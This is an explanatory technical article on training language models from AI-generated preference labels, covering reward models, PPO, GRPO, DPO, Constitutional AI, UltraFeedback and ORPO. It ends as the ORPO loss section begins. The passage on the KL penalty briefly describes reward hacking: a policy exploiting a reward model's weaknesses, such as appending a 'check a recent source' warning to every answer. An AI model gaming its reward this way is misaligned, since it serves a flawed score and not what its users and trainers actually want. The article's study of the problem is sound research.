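# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)

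## What are AI feedback and ORPO, and why are they combined?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training a language model on preferences that another model supplies. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In RLAIF, an AI judge compares the answers instead. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), an algorithm that trains a model in a single stage on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The two fit together easily because the AI judge can mark the pairs that ORPO trains on.

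### From a language model to a preference pair

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of that answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

So the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, and each method below shifts the policy's probability from some answers to others.

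The example used here comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers, and appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because the president could change. The PRISM participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

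The simplest way to use that answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer given the prompt by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The loss has no term for the Zuma answer, so the policy gets no signal about what to avoid. SFT also needs somebody to write good answers. Liu and colleagues point out that this is expensive, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

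Hence the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser).

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A pair records only that one answer beat another. To get from there to a score, RLHF borrows the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

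$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred approaches 1. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these probabilities. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. If two judges disagree because they care about different things, the model can only represent their disagreement as noise.

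A reward model estimates these scores. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. From the South African pair, it learns to score the Ramaphosa answer above the Zuma answer. The Ramaphosa answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these differences led the judge to prefer it.

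Then comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to increase reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and Liu and colleagues warn that an unrestrained policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. In the running example, if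 advice to check a recent source raises the score, the policy might learn to append it to every answer, including answers to arithmetic questions.

Two algorithms for this step appear often in the research. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's reward with the reward predicted by a value function, which is a further copy of the model. It raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward is lower. It stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the policy wrote the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement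 Learning from Human Feedback* that this saves memory but usually requires many more answers per prompt.

### DPO, a shortcut past both steps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

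In words, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

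Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For the South African pair, the trainer measures how far the policy has shifted towards the Ramaphosa answer relative to the reference model, does the same for the Zuma answer, and widens the gap between the two shifts. The update is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on this gap, and Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that the chosen answer can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

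Lambert groups DPO and its many relatives, including ORPO, as *direct alignment* algorithms. ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, and it needs no reference model.

### Who judges, and which algorithm learns

None of these formulas depends on who picked the winner, so an AI judge can take the PRISM participant's place. It reads the question and both answers, perhaps along with a written principle about truthfulness, and names the better one. This produces a preference pair of the same form. A judge whose knowledge ended before Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma in 2018 might well mark the Zuma answer as chosen, and PPO, GRPO, DPO and ORPO would all train on the mistake.

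The source of the preferences and the algorithm that learns from them are therefore separate choices. *What Is Missing* (2026), which proposes a new way for a model to rank answers, uses a form of DPO but stresses that the same rankings could also be used with PPO or GRPO. Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on both HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences from Anthropic, and UltraFeedback, a set labelled by a strong language model. *PrefPO* (2026) uses AI preferences to improve the wording of prompts instead of to train a model.

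The name "RLAIF" obscures this separation. In the original version, as Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* summary describes it, AI preferences train a preference model (called a reward model here), and reinforcement learning then uses that model's scores. The term is now used more loosely. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), for example, applies it to an experiment that uses a judge's verdicts directly in DPO. Lambert classes DPO as "not an RL algorithm". ORPO isn't one either, because in its standard form it doesn't sample answers or maximise a reward. "RLAIF with ORPO" therefore means labelling pairs with AI and then using them for direct alignment.

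| Optimiser | What it learns from | Other models it usually needs | New answers during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores | Reward model, reference model, value function | Yes |
| GRPO | Scores compared within a group of answers | Reward model or automatic checker, reference model | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Reference model | Not in its standard form |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | None | Not in its standard form |

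### Offline and online training

Whether training is offline or online, shown in the table's last column, strongly affects how it goes wrong. In offline training, the judge finishes labelling the dataset before the policy starts learning. The policy will learn any mistakes in the labels that follow a pattern, but it can't discover new ones to exploit. In online training, the judge, or a reward model used in its place, scores answers that the policy has just written. If the judge scores some habit of phrasing too highly, training makes that habit more common. The judge also has to assess answers increasingly unlike those its designers tested it on.

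PPO and GRPO are online by design. DPO and ORPO are offline by default but can also be used online. For example, *What Is Missing* uses online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers as it trains and a model ranks them. So a finding about online training with PPO doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary offline ORPO, though it may well apply to ORPO with fresh labels in every round.

Offline training also has a drawback. The policy learns only from the answers in the dataset, and Lambert thinks this makes the best performance direct alignment can reach slightly lower than that of reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about which answers the dataset should contain. Work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, suggested that some should come from the model in training, so that the loss acts on text the model would produce. According to a later idea, delta learning, the quality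 gap within each pair matters more than which model wrote the answers. Olmo 3's training data therefore paired chosen answers from a large Qwen model with rejected answers from a tiny one. Both results come from DPO-style training. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer directly, so the quality of that answer probably matters more for ORPO than for DPO, but this is an inference.

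### Why combine them

The main attraction of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Training on AI labels can also be quick. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech*, a first DPO run of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 89 judge-labelled pairs took four and a half minutes of GPU time.

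ORPO combines SFT and preference training in a single stage that starts from the pretrained model. The usual DPO recipe begins with a separate SFT stage and keeps a frozen copy of the result as the reference model. Hong and colleagues count two forward passes per batch for ORPO, one for each answer, and four for DPO, which runs both answers through both models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says ORPO needs half the memory. This somewhat overstates ORPO's advantage because, as Lambert points out, a DPO trainer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and drop the reference model, which also cuts peak memory by about half. ORPO's remaining advantage over a DPO setup that does this is that it needs no separate SFT stage.

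Going without a reference model may also have a drawback. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that ORPO can do so because its SFT term anchors the policy to reasonable text, as the KL penalty does in other methods. But a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, which does not depend on the judge's verdicts, whereas ORPO's SFT term pulls it towards the chosen answers, which the judge picks when the feedback comes from AI. If the judge picks Zuma, DPO makes the wrong answer more likely relative to the right one, but the reference model limits how far the policy moves. ORPO makes the same relative change and also trains the policy directly to say "Jacob Zuma". This follows from the form of the losses rather than from an experiment, but it is a reason to care more about the judge's accuracy when using ORPO.

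### From 2022 to the present

By 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT had made the three-stage recipe of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning standard. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the term RLAIF and replaced human labels on harmful content with a model's judgements, guided by a written list of principles.

DPO followed in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF at all. By Lambert's account, people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. UltraFeedback, the first prominent open set of AI-labelled preferences, appeared the same year and helped DPO spread. ORPO has been used with AI feedback since its first paper, in March 2024, whose best-known models were trained on UltraFeedback alone.

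The most advanced training has since moved towards reinforcement learning, first on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, and then with AI judges that score answers against a checklist written for each prompt. Many recipes still use direct alignment. Lambert lists DPO or a variant of it in Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, but mentions no ORPO runs among them. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but not the best one. ORPO still appears in research on small models. For instance, *StoicLLM* (2026) compares it with another direct alignment method for teaching small language models Stoic philosophy.

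## How does a model produce preference labels, and how good are they compared with human ones?

An AI judge labels a pair of answers, numbered 1 and 2, by predicting a single token. The probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" are the preference label. In the best-documented experiment, these labels matched human ones 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge and the task. Human raters liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels. It is less clear how much of the gain from training on AI labels comes from the comparisons themselves, and how much simply from involving a stronger model.

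### Labelling one pair, step by step

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) described a typical procedure in detail in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study comparing AI and human labels. They started from datasets in which people had already compared two answers, so they could check the AI judge's choices against human ones. A developer without such a dataset can sample both answers from the policy. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study of how to derive a constitution from people's reasons and values, drew two answers to each of 4,000 prompts from one fine-tuned Mistral model, using a higher temperature (more randomness) for one so that the two would differ.

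The judge's prompt has up to four parts: a preamble describing the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=" for the judge to complete. For summaries, Lee and colleagues tried a short preamble, in which they simply asked which summary was better, and a long one with definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like the instructions human raters receive.

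The researchers also tried having the judge explain which answer is better and why before giving its verdict. They added this explanation to the prompt, followed by the usual ending, and read off the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2".

Take the South African question again, with invented numbers. The labeller shows the Zuma answer as 1 and the Ramaphosa answer as 2, and the judge gives the token "1" a log-probability of −1.2 and "2" a log-probability of −0.6. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to one:

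$$P(\text{"2"}) = \frac{e^{-0.6}}{e^{-1.2} + e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.65$$

The labeller then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, because judge models tend to pick the answer in one position regardless of its content. Lee and colleagues found that their largest judge model picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%.

| Order shown | Log-probability of "1" | Log-probability of "2" | Share for the Ramaphosa answer |
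|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma first | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.65 |
| Ramaphosa first | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.86 |

The average is about 0.75, so the pair gets a *soft label* of 0.75 for Ramaphosa and 0.25 for Zuma. If a judge gave 0.7 to whichever answer came first, the two passes would average to 0.5, and the label would show a tie instead of a false preference.

A reward model can use the soft label as it stands. Write $p$ for the label and $\Delta$ for the Ramaphosa answer's score minus the Zuma answer's. Training minimises

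$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For $p = 0.75$ that means a gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. A *hard label* sets $p$ to 1, and then the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes.

DPO and ORPO in their standard forms take hard labels. The Ramaphosa answer becomes chosen, the Zuma answer becomes rejected, and the 0.75 is discarded. Training therefore treats pairs the same whether the judge's preference was very strong or very slight.

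Developers can recover some of this information by filtering. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech*, the judge compared 382 pairs in both orders, and only the 307 on which its verdicts agreed went into the dataset. The training and test pairs for DPO came from this dataset. The Ramaphosa pair would pass this filter, but so would a consistent mistake, such as an out-of-date judge picking Zuma in both orders.

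### What makes a label more accurate

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 family of models as judges and measured how often they chose the same output as people did. With the best prompt for each task, the largest model agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. With the short preamble, asking for reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other two tasks, and giving the judge eight of them for summaries cut agreement to 69.8%. Sampling 16 explanations at a high temperature and averaging the resulting labels also lowered agreement, from 78.0% to 72.8%. The researchers suspect that random sampling produced poorer explanations.

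The judge's size mattered much more. On the same summaries, the small PaLM 2 model reached 73.8% and the extra-small one 62.7%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge's 78% accuracy is good in absolute terms, citing an estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the summary dataset. This comparison probably overstates how well the judge does relative to humans, because they measured its accuracy only on summary pairs where the human annotator had expressed high confidence. Those pairs are presumably easier than the ones used for the human estimate.

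### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* uses a model's judgement at two points, the first of which involves no comparison between answers. In one example, a model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to elicit harm, a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app. It then follows one written instruction to identify what is harmful about its answer and another to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the rewritten answer, the model calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

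Anthropic's researchers repeated this critique and revision for four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

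Preference labelling starts with the fine-tuned model writing two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge, usually a plain pretrained model, receives both as options (A) and (B), along with a principle drawn at random. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two options as soft labels. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Drawing from all 16 principles produced a more robust reward model than using only one.

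Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. But when the model was asked to reason first, its explanation usually stated which response was better, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. In the formula above, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, while a clamped label of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. Without the clamp, the trained models learned to give more extreme answers. These results come from training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. ORPO usually trains on pairs with hard labels, so it may carry a similar risk, but this is an inference.

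Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. For the final comparison, crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The people who wrote the older labels had no such instruction, and the researchers think those labels rewarded evasiveness.

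Anthropic's first RLAIF system used both human and AI feedback. Its reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness.

### UltraFeedback and the first ORPO pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback to cover far more than harmlessness. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. It also included different sizes of model from the same family, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

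GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written standard for each score and giving a short rationale. It received all four answers to an instruction at once, which was meant to keep the scoring consistent. This produced scores for 255,864 answers.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on these scores alone and tested it on four sets of human preferences. It matched the human preference 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human-labelled data to the training raised this to 71.0%.

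The scores must be converted into pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The team behind Zephyr, an open chat model, made the conversion that became standard. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the team labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO on this version of the data after removing pairs with identical or empty answers.

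Picking the rejected answer at random can produce pairs with almost equal scores. If four answers score 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5, there is a one-in-three chance that the policy has to learn the difference between 4.75 and 4.5, which may be just noise. For LLM-jp-4, a recent language model, the developers instead paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Because a wide gap in score can go with a wide gap in length, they also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They used DPO, but the selection rule would work unchanged for ORPO.

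*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. So choosing between ratings and direct comparison changes the preference pairs, and therefore what the policy learns, even if the judge stays the same.

ORPO's SFT term trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. Many of these answers are good demonstrations for a small pretrained model. But *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 80% of them came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A policy that already writes better than the chosen answers could get worse by imitating them.

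### Pairs made by revision

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose a different way to obtain pairs, which they call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). No judge compares anything. The policy $M$ writes an answer, a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible, and the order of the pair follows from how it was made:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \mathrm{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

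The original answers and revisions in Constitutional AI would have made pairs like this, but Anthropic used only the revisions, as SFT data.

The changes are small because two independently written answers differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to which is better. The two South African answers, for instance, differed in length and caution as well as accuracy. If a reviser changed only "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa", the policy would learn just about the name.

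Real revisions can change more than the error. In one example from the paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct miscounts the Parisian restaurants in a table as two. GPT-4-turbo corrects this to three, but also adds an unrequested remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The policy learns to prefer both the correction and the remark.

To test the idea, the researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

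| How the pairs were made | Word overlap between the two answers (Jaccard similarity, %) | Characters to change to turn one into the other |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model revises the policy's answer (CLAIR) | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| A judge compares two of the policy's answers | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| A judge compares answers from other models | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| A stronger model's own answer beats the policy's | 24.4 | 1,607 |

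The two answers in each pair were most similar in the CLAIR data, though judged pairs from a single policy came fairly close. Training on the CLAIR pairs also produced the best models. The researchers used their own optimiser, anchored preference optimisation (APO), which controls whether each answer's probability goes up or down. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings track human judgements closely, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo.

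The table's last row is a control in which the stronger model also wrote the winning answers, but without being given the policy's answers. CLAIR did better, so the reviser's greater ability cannot fully explain its results. The researchers compared five objectives, but not ORPO. ORPO's SFT term would also train the policy on the full text of each revision, including any flourishes like the one about Paris.

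### Scores during training

Reinforcement learning can do without pairs altogether. In *direct-RLAIF*, which Lee and colleagues introduced, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and there is no separate reward model. Rather than take the single most likely number, they weight each score by its probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 7, 8 and 9, the weighted score is 8.1. Rescaling from the 1–10 range to −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.58. The weighted score reflects small improvements, such as a shift in probability from 8 to 9, that a single whole number would not show.

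The method also avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, which learn from answers the policy wrote before training began. As training goes on, the policy's new answers resemble those less and less. A general-purpose judge does not depend on the earlier answers.

A developer could use such scores with ORPO by rating several answers to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst, much as the LLM-jp-4 team did for DPO.

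### Lee and colleagues' comparison with human labels

The main experiment compared policies trained with the original human labels against policies trained with labels from the largest PaLM 2 judge, using the same pairs of answers. Each set of labels was used to train a reward model, and the policy was then trained on that model's scores with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. All the policies were extra-small PaLM 2 models. Human raters compared the policies' answers with each other and with those of the starting SFT model, called the baseline here. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately because many answers were equally safe.

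Both kinds of training made answers longer, and raters often favour longer answers, so the researchers also estimated what each result would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| What raters judged | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
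| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpfulness, but AI labels did clearly better for harmlessness. Correcting for length cuts the gains on summaries, measured as the win rate above 50%, by more than half, and by about the same amount for both kinds of label. On a fourth dataset, of preferences from Reddit, neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully beat the baseline after this correction.

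The judge in these experiments was much larger than the policy, so Lee and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, an extra-small PaLM 2 judge labelled the summary pairs for a policy of the same size. Raters preferred this policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, or 59% after correction for length. That is surprisingly good given that the judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on many labels averages out some of the judge's random errors, but not errors that all point the same way.

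The second test used direct-RLAIF. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, and raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. On summaries, a policy trained on direct scores from an extra-small judge beat the baseline 74% of the time (65% corrected) and the same-size policy described above 60% of the time (56% corrected). So a model can improve using feedback from a judge no stronger than itself, at least over one round of training.

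More accurate labels probably help, but the evidence is limited. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies that differed only in the judge's prompt, with label accuracies of 76.1% and 78.0%. Raters preferred the policy with the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction. Yet the reward model used to train that policy predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than the other policy's reward model (74.2% against 77.9%). In the main experiment, reward models trained on human labels also predicted human preferences better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, but did not produce better policies. Agreement with human labels is a useful check on a judge, but it does not reliably predict the quality of the trained policy.

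### Does the gain come from a stronger model?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the open models that had made RLAIF popular had usually gone through SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then received feedback from GPT-4. The feedback stage therefore also brought in a better model. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers instead.

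The researchers used the same set of prompts to train several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the RLAIF runs, they first trained each model with SFT on 10% of the prompts, because more SFT data had added little in an earlier test. They used the remaining 90% to build preference pairs for DPO. Each pair had one answer from the SFT teacher and one from the model itself, and GPT-4 or Claude chose the better one. In the comparison runs, they trained the model only to imitate answers to all the prompts.

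When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers, adding AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers with those of an older GPT-3 model. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that result for every base model, and SFT alone on Claude's answers did the same when Claude was the judge. When the judge had also written the SFT answers, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

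This result is striking because the test favoured RLAIF. The same model, with the same prompt, judged both the training pairs and the final answers, so the RLAIF policies had trained on the preferences that the test measured.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to the 80th percentile, while learning from perfect comparisons of its own answers improves it but leaves it well below that, because it produces hardly any answers good enough to reinforce. Learning from feedback could work better than imitation if the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's.

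The base model also matters. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons when trained on its own preference pairs and 68.5% when trained on pairs made for Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and only 47.6% with Mistral's, so the better pairs helped it little.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues showed that AI labels can replace human labels in a fixed procedure. Sharma and colleagues asked whether anyone with access to a strong model should use that procedure or simply train a model to imitate the strong model's answers. Lee and colleagues did not run that comparison, because their summarisation baseline was trained on summaries from Reddit rather than summaries by the large PaLM 2 model that later acted as judge. But a stronger judge does not easily explain their same-checkpoint result, since the judge and the starting policy were identical. Human raters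 evaluated that result, whereas an AI evaluator produced the scores in Sharma and colleagues' study.

Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to AI feedback. They do not think imitation can replace preferences when the feedback comes from people, who find it easier to compare answers than to write them. A language model may be better at writing an answer than at judging two, and judging can take more compute because the model has to read both answers first.

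ORPO's loss combines imitation with comparison, so if a strong model wrote the chosen answers, an ORPO run could improve mostly through imitation. Testing this requires a comparison with plain SFT on the same chosen answers, because a gain over the untrained model could come from either effect. This point about ORPO is also an inference, since Sharma and colleagues used DPO.

### Costs, and mixing human and AI labels

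Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for about $0.06, including reasoning and a second pass with the summaries in the opposite order. A human label cost about $0.67, or roughly eleven times as much. Neither figure includes the work of training annotators or setting up the judge. The gap has since widened because AI labels have become cheaper while, as Lambert notes, the cost of human labour has stayed roughly constant.

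Simply mixing human and AI labels did not help in Lee and colleagues' experiment. They trained one reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. They suggest other ways to combine the two, such as starting with AI feedback and refining the policy with human feedback.

Lambert describes more recent studies in which the best results came when people labelled a set of difficult pairs and an AI judge labelled the rest. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) examines a design in which a small model learns from labelled data and then labels a much larger unlabelled set. It argues that the strongest models do not necessarily give much better feedback. This may not contradict the poor results from the extra-small PaLM 2 judge, because Lee and colleagues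 did not train that judge on preference labels.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats AI labels as systematically biased and develops corrections for DPO and for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Such corrections might be needed because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more AI labels reduces the noise but not the bias.

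### AI feedback in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, with an updated constitution. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to refer to its written policies directly. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's work on its Nemotron models combines human preferences bought from Scale AI with feedback from language models. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback but expects larger operations to add human data eventually, and reports that many companies consider their human data a major technical advantage.

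Judge models now more commonly write out their reasoning and then name the better response, so developers read the verdict from the text instead of from token probabilities. Developers have released several models built specifically for judging, but few documented training recipes use them because the leading general models are already trained extensively to judge.

The biggest change is the use of *rubrics*, checklists written for each prompt. They spread from late 2024 as developers looked for ways to use reinforcement learning on tasks without a checkable answer. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It has hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as using clear and engaging language.

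A model usually writes the rubric as well. In one method for science questions, it receives the question and a reference answer and produces 7 to 20 criteria. Desirable features get a weight from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. A rubric for the South African question might give 5 points for naming Cyril Ramaphosa and 2 for warning that the information could be out of date. GPT-4's answer would earn 7 points and the Zuma answer none. An answer of just "Cyril Ramaphosa" would earn 5. The rubric thus scores correctness and caution separately, which a single verdict on the pair could not do.

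This level of detail requires a new rubric for every prompt, although developers often begin with a general one for each subject. Lambert reports meaningful gains in scientific reasoning and factuality from rubric-based reinforcement learning. To use rubrics with ORPO, a developer would have to convert the total scores back into chosen and rejected answers, which would discard the separate judgements on each criterion.

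## How does ORPO turn preference pairs into a training signal?

ORPO trains a model to imitate the chosen answer and adds a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The penalty is needed because imitation alone can also make the rejected answer more likely. At the settings Hong and colleagues used for their main models, imitation accounts for most of the training signal.

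### Why imitation alone falls short

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. The probability of the rejected answers, which the model never trained on, rose along with that of the chosen answers, and some rejected answers became more likely than the chosen ones.

Raising one token's probability lowers the probability of the alternatives at that position, but only in the context of the chosen answer. The chosen and rejected answers usually share a language, a topic and a conversational format, and the model gets better at all three. For example, a pretrained model might respond to the South African question by writing more questions. Once SFT has taught it to answer, both "Cyril Ramaphosa" and "Jacob Zuma" become more likely.

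Hong and colleagues see some good in this, because the model is adapting to the kind of text it should produce. But SFT has no way to separate good answers from bad ones. An earlier technique, unlikelihood training, penalises the model for giving high probability to unwanted tokens, such as recently used words that would make the text repetitive. Somebody has to specify those tokens, whereas ORPO uses the rejected answer in each preference pair.

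### The loss

ORPO first converts each answer's probability into an average per token:

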